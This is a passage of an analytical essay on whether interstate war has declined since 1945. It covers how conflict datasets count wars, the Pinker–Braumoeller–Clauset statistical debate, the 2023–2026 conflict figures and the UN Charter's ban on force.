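# Whether Interstate War Has Declined, and What That Implies for Arms Restraint in the Age of AI

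## How interstate wars are counted, and what the counts show since 1945

Interstate war is sustained fighting between the armed forces of states. It differs from civil war, in which a government fights an armed group on its own territory, and from colonial war, in which a state fights a movement abroad that has no state of its own. For centuries the great powers, the militarily strongest states of their time, fought one another repeatedly, and twice in the first half of the twentieth century their wars spread across much of the world. They have not fought a general war since 1945. Scholars disagree about whether this reflects a lasting change in how states behave. The question matters for the prospects of arms restraint, which means any limit that states accept on building, deploying or using weapons, whether by treaty, informal understanding or unilateral choice. How likely a government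 thinks war is will affect which of these limits it is willing to risk.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the years after 1945 the "long peace" in a 1987 book. The term now refers to the period since 1945, which has had no direct general war between great powers and few very large interstate wars. That period still includes the wars in Korea and Vietnam and the eight-year war between Iran and Iraq. The claim about great powers depends on which countries count as great powers. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea, and *Is War Declining?* (Mogensen 2021), a philosopher's notes on the literature, reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker treats that war as a marginal case of great-power war. It also cites the network scientist Aaron Clauset, who complains that scholars have no clear consensus on when China became a great power.

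In the same period, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter has forbidden member states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state, or in any other way inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. Earlier centuries had no close equivalent. The rule covers threats and limited strikes as well as full-scale war, so a clash too small to appear on any list of wars can still violate it.

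### The decline thesis

Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) is the best-known statement of the view that war is disappearing. Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence, including homicide, has declined over long stretches of history, and he identified three drops in war. The first began about 5,000 years ago with the first true states. The second followed the Second World War, when the great powers largely stopped fighting one another. The third came around the end of the Cold War, when wars of all types became less common. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he attributes these declines to the modern state, commerce and a cosmopolitan outlook, which strengthened empathy, self-control and reason against predation and revenge.

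He had predecessors and allies. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2020) names Richard Rosecrance, John Mueller, Francis Fukuyama and Joshua Goldstein among those who have discussed the thesis in books. Mueller's 1989 book already had "the obsolescence of major war" in its subtitle. Reiter also points out why interstate war is the central case. Few people would argue that civil wars, insurgencies or terrorism are disappearing, so if the thesis fails for wars between states, it probably fails for other kinds of conflict too.

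The columnist Jonathan Power recalls in *More War Or More Peace?* that the opening pages of Pinker's book call the decline uneven and say it is not guaranteed to continue. Several bad years therefore cannot refute Pinker, though evidence that the earlier decline never happened could. Most of the scholarly argument has been about whether it happened.

### What goes into a count

Pinker relied mostly on the Correlates of War project, associated with the University of Michigan, whose records start in 1816. The project counts a conflict between states as an interstate war if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. It keeps a separate list of militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A missile strike or a border skirmish is enough to be included in that list.

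The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, has data from 1946 onward and uses a much lower threshold. It records an interstate conflict when fighting between states over a stated disagreement causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, and calls the conflict a war only if it causes at least 1,000 in a year. Reiter and two colleagues compiled a list of interstate wars with at least 500 battle deaths. The Escola de Cultura de Pau, a peace research institute in Barcelona, uses a threshold of 100 deaths in a year, but also includes conflicts with fewer deaths if they seriously damage territory or people's security.

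In May 2025, after a terrorist attack on tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, India and Pakistan exchanged strikes for four days. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) puts the dead at around 70, including soldiers and civilians, and notes that this was the first time since both countries acquired nuclear weapons that they had fired missiles deep into each other's territory. The clash was an interstate conflict under Uppsala's rules, but not a war under the Correlates of War project's 1,000-death threshold or Reiter's threshold of 500. It easily qualifies as a militarized dispute, but so would a far less dangerous exchange of fire. Deaths are a poor guide to danger when both sides have nuclear weapons, and none of the thresholds corrects for that.

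A high threshold can also exclude wars from the postwar record. Reiter and his colleagues found several missing from the Correlates of War list, including fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s, France and Tunisia in 1961, and Indonesia and Malaysia later in the 1960s. The standard list therefore undercounts Cold War conflicts and can make the period look more peaceful than it was.

UCDP also applies its 1,000-death threshold for war to each calendar year separately. It has listed Iran and Israel as an active interstate conflict since 2018, at first mainly because of Israeli airstrikes on Iranian positions in Syria. Its best estimates for 2018 to 2024 add up to about 1,640 deaths, but no single year came near 1,000, so UCDP did not class the conflict as a war in any of them. Something as small as a tweet can satisfy its rule about a stated disagreement. UCDP dates the disagreement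 between Iran and Israel to a tweet by Ayatollah Khamenei in November 2014, because it included a call for armed resistance.

A battle death is a death that fighting causes directly, but datasets differ on whether to include civilians. Historical series generally leave them out, mainly because reliable figures are hard to get. UCDP includes civilians who die in crossfire or indiscriminate bombing, but it excludes deaths from hunger and disease and counts deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians separately. Of the roughly 244,600 people UCDP recorded as killed in organized violence in 2025, about 76,500 died in such deliberate attacks, most of them in Sudan.

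If civilians make up a growing share of the dead, then a fall in battle deaths exaggerates the improvement. The political scientist Mary Kaldor claimed in 1999 that soldiers were 85 to 90 percent of war casualties around 1900 and that civilians were about 80 percent by the 1990s. Pinker rejects this claim, drawing on work by Adam Roberts, who found that civilians were about 40 percent of casualties in Bosnia in the 1990s but at least 75 percent in Iraq after 2003. Mogensen seems right that Roberts weakened the evidence for Kaldor's claim without establishing a long-run trend of his own. Kaldor has also written that the data point to an overall decline in war deaths.

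### What "has war declined?" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up several questions that have different answers: how many wars begin in a decade, how often each pair of states fights when it has the chance, how many people a typical war kills, and how many people per 100,000 die in war.

The number of wars per pair of states can fall sharply even when the number of wars stays the same, because pairs multiply much faster than states. Suppose a world of 10 states has 9 wars in a decade. There are 45 possible pairs, so there is one war for every 5 pairs. Now suppose empires break up, the number of states doubles to 20, and the next decade again has 9 wars. There are now 190 pairs, so there is about one war for every 21 pairs, and the rate per pair has fallen by more than three-quarters.

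Most of those pairs could never fight, however. Suppose each state has only 4 others within reach. The number of pairs within reach then rises from 20 to 40, and the rate of war per pair falls by half. The same history therefore supports three different findings. If the number of wars had instead doubled to 18, the rate per pair within reach would have stayed the same, and one could describe that world as either twice as violent or no more warlike than before.

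Researchers have just as much freedom in how they measure deaths. They distinguish a war's severity (total battle deaths), its intensity (battle deaths as a share of the combatants' combined prewar population) and its prevalence (battle deaths as a share of world population). The Second World War is the most severe war ever fought, but Mogensen reports that it ranks below three lesser-known wars in intensity: the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay in the 1930s, and the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88, which was fought in the middle of the long peace.

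Pinker ranked history's violent episodes by deaths relative to world population and put the Second World War ninth, well behind the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China. Mogensen finds Pinker's figure of 36 million deaths in that rebellion implausible. The figure comes from comparing census totals from before and after the rebellion, which had wrecked the administration that took the census. In 2013, the Human Security Report Project divided each episode's deaths by its years of fighting, and on that measure the Second World War is the deadliest event of at least the last thousand years.

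Prevalence also falls when world population grows, even if wars kill as many people as before. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, emphasized this problem. World population was about 2.5 billion in 1950 and is now above 8 billion. Uppsala counted 94,700 people killed in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025, or about 1.2 for every 100,000 people alive. The same number of deaths in 1950 would have been 3.8 per 100,000. Armies do not grow as fast as populations, so Braumoeller thought deaths per head would probably have fallen even if states were as ready to fight as ever.

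That is a fair objection to using deaths per head to measure how peaceful states are, but not to using them to measure risk, since a person picked at random today is less likely to die in a war of a given size. Braumoeller accepted this. He wrote that some people study war as a public health problem while he wanted to understand it as organized behavior, and that there was no arguing about which to care about. When Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel tested deaths per head in 2020, the evidence leaned toward a decline, most clearly with 1950 as the dividing line.

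### Willingness to fight, and deaths that medicine prevents

Braumoeller thought the best evidence about states' behavior was how often governments take actions that risk war, which he measured using the record of militarized disputes. The Mershon Center's outline of the project reports that the raw number of uses of force held fairly even through the First World War and then rose steadily. The number of states was rising too, so he divided each year's uses of force by the number of pairs of states that could have fought. He then kept only "politically relevant" pairs, dropping cases such as Bolivia and Botswana, two small countries on different continents with nothing to fight over. On that measure, he found essentially no change in two hundred years.

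His book *Only the Dead* (2019) gives more mixed results. For conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths, Mogensen reports, Braumoeller found that the rate per relevant pair of states rose over most of the two centuries and then fell significantly around the end of the Cold War. Excluding the world wars, the Cold War was the most conflict-ridden peacetime period since Napoleon. When he applied a stricter threshold of 100 battle deaths or a thousand troops in combat, the drop after the Cold War disappeared, and he found no sign of a change in 1945. "No trend" is therefore a rough summary, because the results vary with the threshold. But none of them shows a steady fall in readiness to use force, which we would expect if states had generally become more peaceful.

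This weakens Pinker's case, though less than it might seem. A single missile strike counts as a use of force, whereas the long peace concerns great powers and very large wars. States could skirmish as often as they did generations ago and still have become better at stopping before a skirmish grows. Braumoeller looked for evidence that wars had become less likely to escalate and was not persuaded by what he found, but that argument depends on the statistics of rare events. Choosing which pairs of states are relevant also involves judgment. A measure that divides by opportunities to fight will show no change in a world with more states and proportionally more fighting, though the people living in it might consider it more violent.

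Reiter accepted Braumoeller's finding that war did not become rarer during the Cold War, but suggested in July 2020 that Pinker's peace had perhaps only arrived late. He observed that the world had gone seventeen years without an interstate war, with the arguable exception of Russia's undeclared campaign in Ukraine, and that this was the longest such stretch since before Napoleon. But Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war in September 2020, and Russia invaded Ukraine on a far larger scale in February 2022. The calm since 2003 also depended on Reiter's threshold of 500 deaths. Uppsala's list includes active conflicts between Cambodia and Thailand in 2011, India and Pakistan in each of the eight years from 2013, and Iran and Israel from 2018.

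Tanisha Fazal, another political scientist, argues in "Dead Wrong?" (2014) that death counts capture a shrinking share of the violence because soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them. By her figures, which Mogensen summarizes, armies around 1750 had fewer than two wounded for each soldier killed, and modern armies have more than six.

The effect can also lower the number of recorded wars, even if states are no more peaceful, because the lists only include wars with a minimum number of deaths. Suppose a war leaves 3,000 soldiers dead or wounded. At two wounded for each death, 1,000 of them die and the war makes the Correlates of War list. At six wounded for each death, about 430 die, which is too few for that list and also below Reiter's threshold of 500.

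Fazal gives the main reply in her own article, where she concluded that the available data still showed the number of war casualties falling, even after adding the wounded and allowing for better care. Better medicine also cannot account for the absence of any war on the scale of the world wars. Going from two wounded per death to six cuts the deaths from a given number of casualties by a little more than half, which is enough to push a mid-sized war under a threshold and to make comparisons of death rates across centuries unreliable.

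### The record from 2023 to 2026

The recent figures need the same care. *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (Uppsala University, 2026) reports that the number of interstate conflicts on Uppsala's list rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. The yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) reports a rise from three to six. The table compares SIPRI's list with the eight conflicts named in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, Kate Bartlett's report for the American broadcaster NPR (Bartlett, 2026).

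| Conflict in 2025 | Uppsala's list, from Bartlett | SIPRI's list | War by Uppsala's 1,000-death rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | yes | yes, with North Korea | yes |
| Iran–Israel | yes | yes, with the United States | yes |
| India–Pakistan | yes | yes | no |
| Cambodia–Thailand | yes | yes | no |
| Afghanistan–Pakistan | yes | yes | no |
| Israel–Syria | yes | no | no |
| Israel–Yemen | yes | no | no |
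| United States and United Kingdom–Yemen | yes | no | no |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo–Rwanda | no | yes | not on Uppsala's interstate list |

The two lists share five conflicts. Two of the three that only Uppsala includes involve the Houthis, the movement that controls Yemen's capital, Sanaa. Most states recognize a rival government, but Uppsala has treated the Houthis as the government of Yemen since they took the city in 2015. It therefore counts American, British and Israeli strikes on them as fighting between states. Escola de Cultura de Pau calls the Houthis an armed group, which would put the same strikes in another category. SIPRI's list leaves out both Yemen conflicts and Israel's strikes on Syria, but it does include the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. Rwanda takes part in that fighting largely by backing the M23 rebels, so a researcher can also classify it as a civil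 war with foreign support.

Only two of the eight were wars by the 1,000-death threshold. The fighting between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 percent of all battle-related deaths in the world. The conflict between Iran and Israel passed the threshold for the first time, in the twelve-day air and missile war of June 2025. The best estimate for the year is 1,222 deaths, and the low estimate is 1,094. The border fighting between Cambodia and Thailand killed 252 people by UCDP's best estimate, and the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan killed far fewer. Uppsala's announcement uses "wars" only for Russia–Ukraine and Iran–Israel, and "conflicts" for the others it names.

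The record therefore holds only at the 25-death level. Two interstate wars have occurred in the same year before, as in 1971, when India and Pakistan fought during the Vietnam War. None of the eight conflicts set one great power directly against another, so the long peace still holds in the narrow sense. The small conflicts still matter, because two of them involved nuclear-armed Pakistan, and the conflict between Iran and Israel stayed below the threshold for war for seven years before crossing it.

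Some of the increase also comes from classification. Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel, Afghanistan–Pakistan and the American and British campaign in Yemen were already active in 2024. Of the four additions, India–Pakistan and Cambodia–Thailand were old disputes that flared up again. Israel–Yemen was added partly because its classification changed. Israel and the Houthis had already been bombing each other, but UCDP had treated the Houthis as supporters of Hamas in the Gaza war. According to UCDP's *Israel - Yemen* page, that changed when Israel declared on 26 December 2024 that it meant to eliminate the Houthi leadership, which gave the two sides a dispute of their own. The violence then grew too, and an Israeli strike in August 2025 killed around a dozen Houthi ministers, including the prime minister. Half of the eight conflicts belong to one connected struggle in the Middle East, and Israel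 was a party to three of them.

The two institutes disagree on whether 2025 was deadlier than 2024. SIPRI, which uses data from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), reports that conflict-related deaths of all kinds fell from 249,000 to 238,000. Uppsala's total for organized violence rose from about 187,000 to 244,600. Sudan explains much of the gap. SIPRI lists 18,447 deaths for the whole country, while Uppsala's researchers attribute tens of thousands to the massacres after the fall of one city, El Fasher. SIPRI warns that other public sources give higher figures in some cases. The disagreement over interstate fighting is smaller but still large. ACLED counts 78,350 deaths in Ukraine and 1,856 in Russia, about 14,500 fewer than Uppsala counts for the same war.

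There is no full annual count for 2026 yet. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, the yearly survey that the Peace Research Institute Oslo draws from Uppsala's data, says that the rise in conflict between states has continued with a war between the United States and Iran. In 2025 Uppsala had listed the United States only as a supporting party on Israel's side. A personal website, *The Peace That Never Came*, gives 3,334 deaths for the first 31 days of the new war. That number is unconfirmed, but the war would pass the 1,000 mark even if the true number were a third of it. Fighting between Israel and Hezbollah in Lebanon also intensified in May 2026, and ACLED expected it to continue despite a ceasefire that Israel and the Lebanese government agreed on 4 June. Because Hezbollah is not a state, deaths in that fighting will not add to the interstate count for 2026 unless Lebanon's own forces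 join in.

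## Whether the lull in very large wars could be chance

Very large wars were also rare before 1945. If they occur at random, long gaps between them are normal, and eight decades without a third world war might be just luck. To test this, researchers need a model of how often wars would begin, and how large they would grow, if nothing had changed. Most scholars in this dispute start with one from the 1940s.

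### Richardson's model

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied the wars of 1820 to 1945 and found two regularities. First, wars began at a constant average rate, and a new one was equally likely in any year, however long ago the last had started. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Second, the sizes of wars followed a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Above some minimum size, the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a constant. Together, these regularities describe a stationary process, one in which the probabilities of a war starting and of it reaching a given size do not change over time.

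The exponent determines how quickly wars become rarer as their size increases. Modern estimates put it near 1.53, which means that a war that reaches a given size has a chance of 10^(−0.53), or about 0.3, of reaching ten times that size. Of 1,000 wars with more than 7,000 deaths, we should expect about 295 to exceed 70,000, about 87 to exceed 700,000 and about 26 to exceed 7 million, whereas under a bell curve we would expect none to exceed 7 million.

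With an exponent below 2, the average size of a war does not settle on a fixed value as more wars are counted. A single war can kill more people than all the others combined, and until it happens, the wars on record look mild. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) compares this to a line of Americans whose heights follow a power law but have the same average as real heights, about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along the line would pass very short people for a long time and might wrongly conclude that Americans were getting shorter.

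Richardson did not take a firm position on whether war was declining. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) quotes his final view that the variations in his record might be merely random. He also saw a suggestion, but not proof, that mankind had become less warlike since 1829.

### A test on 95 wars

Clauset turned Richardson's model into a formal test of the long peace. He first published it in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and explained it more fully in the 2019 chapter. The test uses the 95 interstate wars in the Correlates of War list that began between 1823 and 2003. Their battle deaths range from 1,000 in the smallest wars to 16,634,907 in the Second World War.

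He first checked whether Richardson's two rules fit these wars. A power law with an exponent of 1.53, give or take 0.07, fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths well. When he generated artificial sets of wars from that curve, about 78 percent strayed from it at least as far as the real wars do. The gaps between onsets, which average 1.91 years, fit their rule less closely. The equivalent figure for them was 13 percent, but researchers usually reject a model only when this figure is below 5 percent.

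He then defined a "large" war as one in the top quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which is far below the scale of a world war. There were 19 such wars in 1823–1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of them began between 1914 and 1939. There were five in 1940–2003, or one every 12.8 years. Wars count from the year they start, so the Second World War falls in the earlier period.

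To test how unusual this lull was, Clauset simulated many alternative histories. He kept the real starting years of all 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, which broke any link between date and size. About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years or more with five or fewer large wars. Only 11 percent contained a burst like that of the world wars, with ten or more large wars in 27 years. By this test, the violence of 1914–1939 is more unusual than the calm that followed.

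A direct calculation makes the lull look much more unusual. Before 1940, 19 large wars began in 117 years. At that rate, we would expect 10.4 in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003, but only five began. In a Poisson process with 10.4 expected events, the chance of exactly k events is e^(−10.4) × 10.4^k / k!. Summing this for k from 0 to 5 gives a probability of about 0.05, or one in 19, for a period at least that quiet. Using the rate for the whole record instead, 24 large wars in 181 years, lowers the expected number to 8.5 and raises the probability to 0.15.

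The direct calculation gives 0.15 and the simulations give 0.62 mostly because the calculation considers only the years 1940–2003, whereas the simulations count a lull anywhere in the record. A 64-year window can start in any of 118 years, from 1823 to 1940. These windows overlap, so they are far from 118 independent tries, but even three independent tries at 0.15 would produce at least one lull 39 percent of the time. The unevenness of the record also contributes to the gap. According to Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, wars in the Correlates of War list began only half as often in the nineteenth century as later. The simulations keep the real starting years, so they easily produce a lull in that century.

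Allowing for the search is right if people became interested in the postwar decades only because those decades were quiet. If the lull had come in 1850–1913, scholars would be arguing about that period instead. But 1945 also brought nuclear weapons and the UN Charter, which are reasons to single out that year regardless of what followed. If those reasons are persuasive, the lower figures deserve more weight.

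The data end in 2003, but the lull has continued. If the war between Russia and Ukraine is the only one since then to have passed 26,625 battle deaths, there have been six large wars in the 87 years from 1940 to 2026, where the pre-1940 rate would predict about 14. The chance of six or fewer is about 0.013 at that rate, or about 0.09 at the average rate for the whole period since 1823. By this rough measure, chance has become a weaker explanation since Clauset wrote, despite the war in Ukraine.

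In his own, more demanding projection, he extended the postwar rate of one large war every 12.8 years into the future and calculated when 95 percent of simulated histories would have accumulated more large wars than that rate would produce. He found that this would happen about a century after 2003. If there had been no large wars at all after 2003, the date would have come only a few decades sooner.

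### The odds of another war as deadly as the Second World War

If the process is unchanged, the model also forecasts a 37 percent chance of at least one interstate war as deadly as the Second World War in a century. Of the 95 wars, 51 (about 54 percent) had at least 7,061 deaths. The Second World War had 2,356 times that many, and the share of wars above the 7,061 threshold that should be at least as deadly is 2,356^(−0.53), or 0.0163. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.0088, or about one interstate war in 114. At one new war every 1.91 years, a century has about 52 wars and therefore 0.46 wars of that size on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.46), or 0.37.

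Clauset puts the chance at 0.43. He fitted the model to many resampled versions of the data instead of relying on a single best estimate, and the effects of higher and lower exponents do not cancel out. An exponent of 1.46 would raise the chance to 0.55 and an exponent of 1.60 would lower it to 0.23, and the average of the two is 0.39. The cut-off of 7,061 deaths also varies between resampled versions, which probably explains most of the difference between 0.39 and 0.43.

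The same inputs imply about a 69 percent chance that the 81 years since 1945 would pass without a war as deadly as the Second World War. When people speak of the long peace, they most often have in mind that no third world war has happened. That provides almost no statistical evidence that the danger has fallen, because we should expect it whether or not the danger has fallen.

### What a failure to find change can show

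Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb had made a starker version of this argument in 2016. They collected 565 wars, starting with Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in the first century, and analysed them with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events in a series. They found the record consistent with an unchanging process and concluded that claims that the risk had changed had no scientific basis.

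Their warning about tails is sound, and Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, illustrate it with numbers even though they disagree with the conclusion. On one list, two of the 362 wars up to 1945 were at least as large as the First World War, a rate of about 0.006 per war. At that rate, there is about a 30 percent chance that 200 wars would pass without another that large, so a serious danger could go unnoticed for generations.

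Cirillo and Taleb's conclusion is weaker. They have refused to let other researchers examine their data, so nobody else can check the result. They also fitted one model to two thousand years of wars without testing for a break at any particular date. Spagat and van Weezel compare this to flipping a coin 565 times, where the chance of heads is 0.5 for the first 500 flips and 0.3 for the last 65. A test of all 565 flips together would probably miss the change.

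Clauset did test the postwar period separately, but his test also has limited power, so it can easily miss a real change. Suppose the rate of large wars halved in 1940. The old rate would produce an expected 10.4 large wars in 64 years, and a test at the 5 percent level would detect the fall only if there were four or fewer. At the halved rate, this would happen about 41 percent of the time, so the test would miss the fall more often than not.

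The problem is worse for the very largest wars. Spagat and van Weezel point out that no war since 1945 has come near 5 million battle deaths, so the data would look the same if wars above that size had become almost impossible. One could fail to reject that hypothesis as easily as Clauset failed to reject the hypothesis of no change. They add that the 5 percent significance threshold is arbitrary, and that if another hundred peaceful years would discredit the no-change model, fifty should already cast doubt on it.

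Clauset accepts that his analysis cannot rule out a change, but says that any change cannot have been dramatic. He is right about wars with more than 26,625 deaths if "dramatic" means that they have nearly disappeared. Had their rate fallen by 90 percent in 1940, we would expect one such war by 2003, and the chance of five or more would be below half a percent. The analysis cannot rule out that their rate fell by half, or that world wars have disappeared. Still, anyone who thinks the danger of a very large war has fallen needs grounds other than the lull, such as a persuasive account of what changed in how states behave.

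### Tests that search for a break

Several groups have used change-point analysis, a method for finding the date when a series' statistical properties most plausibly changed. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, applied it to the same 95 wars. They allowed for a power-law tail but modelled wars of every size instead of only the largest, so they had more data. They found evidence that the series was not stationary, and the most likely change point was 1950, the year the Korean War began.

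Later slides by the statistician Nils Lid Hjort, one of the three, report a significant shift in the size threshold for the largest quarter of wars, but no significant shift in the size of the median war (*The CAS Year*, Hjort, 2022). The p-value for the first shift is 0.022, meaning that a shift at least this large would appear about 2 percent of the time if nothing had changed. The date of the change is much less certain than the change itself. Hjort told the magazine Apollon that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

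An earlier analysis shows how much the result can depend on a few wars. In a 2018 blog post for the University of Oslo, Hjort looked only at the 51 wars with more than 7,061 deaths and found the sharpest contrast between those before and after February 1965, when the American phase of the Vietnam War began. The exponent was 1.45 for the 37 earlier wars and 1.93 for the 14 later ones. If we change only the exponent in the calculation above, the chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War is 57 percent with the first value and 2 percent with the second. There are only 14 later wars, all far less deadly than the Second World War, so they give us little basis for choosing between these estimates.

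Hjort reported a p-value of 0.007 for the contrast, but that figure assumes he picked 1965 beforehand, when it was the date at which the contrast was greatest. His broader test for any change over time did not reject the no-change model, and a version designed to detect a single break gave a p-value of 0.06. The same search problem explains the difference between 0.15 and 0.62 in Clauset's case, but here it weakens the evidence for a decline.

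Fagan and colleagues took the most care to guard against false alarms. They did not assume a date or number of breaks, and they first tested their methods on artificial power-law data. When the artificial data contained no break, one method still found three or more in over 60 percent of trials, and the other found at least one in about 45 percent. The team therefore placed most confidence in breaks that both methods found.

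In the Correlates of War data for wars of all kinds, including civil and colonial ones, the analysis found two breaks, one just before the First World War and one just after the Second. The results were less clear in a second dataset, compiled by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, which had possible breaks around the same times and others in the 1840s, the mid-1930s and 1994. The evidence for the 1994 break was firm only when the analysis divided deaths by world population.

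Breaks in 1910 and 1950 support the long peace in one sense, since wars after 1950 look different from those just before. But they also fit a history in which the world wars were an exceptional episode, followed by a return to something like earlier conditions. Fagan and colleagues describe their result as supporting the long peace through an argument about a "great violence". To judge whether 1950 began something new, we have to compare the period since then with the nineteenth century, for which the records are worst.

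Spagat and van Weezel used a simpler method in the working paper that preceded their 2020 test. They took Gleditsch's list of 362 wars up to 1945 and 212 after it, again including civil wars, and measured deaths as a share of world population. For every size of war, they calculated the share of earlier wars that had reached it and how likely the later record would be if that share had stayed the same. The Second World War was the largest of the 362 earlier wars, so the chance of no war that large among the next 212 is (361/362)^212, or 0.56. The chance is 0.31 for wars at least as large as the First World War, and 0.17 for wars at least as large as the American Civil War, the third largest.

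None of these is close to 0.05. When they moved the dividing line to 1950, many of the values fell below 0.05 and some below 0.01, because the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War then fell in the earlier period. The result is fragile because it depends so heavily on which side of the line two wars fall. They also found nothing similar without adjusting for population. van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods, which give a probability that a decline has occurred. For raw deaths, the average probability never rose above 0.37. For deaths adjusted for population, it was at least 0.66 with a break in 1947.

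Together, these studies make it more likely than not that wars became smaller after about 1950, at least relative to world population. They do not establish that the risk of a world war has fallen, because most of their statistical strength comes from far smaller wars.

### The wars missing from the list

Most of these results, on both sides, rest on the Correlates of War data, which has serious gaps. For the years before 1920, the project generally counts a war as interstate only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. Spagat and colleagues show that, as a result, none of the 38 wars listed between 1816 and 1913 is in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, and China appears to be at peace until 1884 because the list leaves out the Opium Wars. The 1816 start date also excludes the Napoleonic Wars. These gaps make the nineteenth century look calmer than it was, and so make the period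 after 1950 look like less of an improvement.

In *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (2006), Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett had earlier criticized the death figures themselves, arguing that irregularities in the data had misled other researchers into seeing a constant risk of death in battle. Their revised figures fell after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. Most of the irregularities arise in comparisons of interstate wars with civil and colonial wars, for which the project's figures often include deaths outside battle. As Spagat and colleagues note, the problem does not affect Clauset's interstate series, but it does affect the studies that pooled different kinds of war, several of which had found a decline.

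Their alternative is Project Mars, a dataset by the political scientist Jason Lyall that covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. It includes a war if organized armies fought each other directly and at least 500 people died on the battlefield, whether or not European governments recognized the belligerents. Of these wars, 203 began in the 151 years up to 1950, or 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be below 0.0001. For wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths, the equivalent probability is a little over 0.03.

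This is the best evidence that wars of some kind have become less frequent, but it covers more than wars between states. Project Mars includes the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars, as well as campaigns of colonial conquest. Part of the drop probably occurred because empires had run out of independent peoples to conquer. The evidence is also weaker for larger wars. When Spagat and colleagues measured size by absolute deaths, they found no good evidence of a slowdown among the largest quarter of wars. They rightly add that this proves little, since even for wars above the median size their test had less than an even chance of detecting a 30 percent fall.

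### How wars become large

All these tests treat the size of a war as a single draw from a distribution. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) asked how wars reach their final size. A war can become large by starting with intense fighting, by lasting a long time or by growing more intense. Using yearly estimates of battle deaths for 1946–2008, they divided each year's deaths by the previous year's, so a result of 2 means that deaths doubled.

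The large wars had escalated, and most were neither the longest wars nor the most violent at the start. In any further year of fighting, a conflict had about a 10 percent chance of becoming roughly twice as deadly and a 1 percent chance of becoming ten times as deadly or more. Decreases were about as likely as increases of the same proportion. If a war kills 5,000 people in its first year and the annual death toll grows tenfold in each of the next two, it will have killed 555,000 by the end of the third.

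Very large civil wars tended to become less intense in the following year. Large interstate wars showed no such tendency, perhaps because states can tax, conscript and bring in allies on a scale that rebels cannot. If that is right, an interstate war that is already large is not necessarily near its peak.

Clauset and colleagues simulated interstate wars using the escalation rates of 1946–2008 and got a distribution of war sizes close to the actual one for 1823–2003, including the world wars. Simulations without escalation produced too few large wars. Escalation patterns from the long peace are therefore enough to generate wars on the old scale, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that modern wars can no longer grow.

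However, the data on wars between states are thin, with only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 conflicts. The researchers therefore used the escalation rates of civil wars, after finding no significant difference between the two. They then multiplied the starting sizes by 20, and got the closest match to the historical sizes by letting each war escalate twice a year. Other adjustments also reproduced those sizes. This shows that such escalation could account for the largest wars, but a model built mainly on civil wars cannot establish whether nuclear-armed governments would let a war between them grow in the same way.

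## What the UN Charter forbids, and how states have argued around it

Wars seem to have become smaller after about 1950, but the statistics cannot identify the cause. The law had changed a few years earlier, with the UN Charter of 1945. States had already renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, but that pact did not clearly cover force short of war and set up no body to deal with violators. The Charter covered lesser uses of force too, and gave a new Security Council the job of dealing with states that broke the peace. If the Charter helped produce the long peace, there should be some evidence that it affected governments that were ready to fight.

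### The rule, its exceptions and the veto

Article 2(4) applies to force by one state against another, whatever the motive. For decades some lawyers read the words "territorial integrity or political independence" as narrowing the ban, so that it would not cover a raid to rescue citizens or stop a massacre. Claus Kress's *On the Principle of Non-Use of Force in Current International Law* says that nobody seriously defends this reading any more. Economic pressure does not count as force, a limit that Western governments have defended since 1945 over the objections of developing countries. A cyberattack can count if it is likely to injure people or damage property. A government may also invite foreign troops onto its territory, though lawyers disagree about when a government fighting a civil war loses that power.

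The Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on force. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately. The second exception is force that the Council authorizes under Chapter VII after finding a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

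The drafters expected member states to provide troops for the Council to command, but no state ever has. After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, the Council instead authorized willing states to drive Iraq out, and it has relied on such authorizations ever since.

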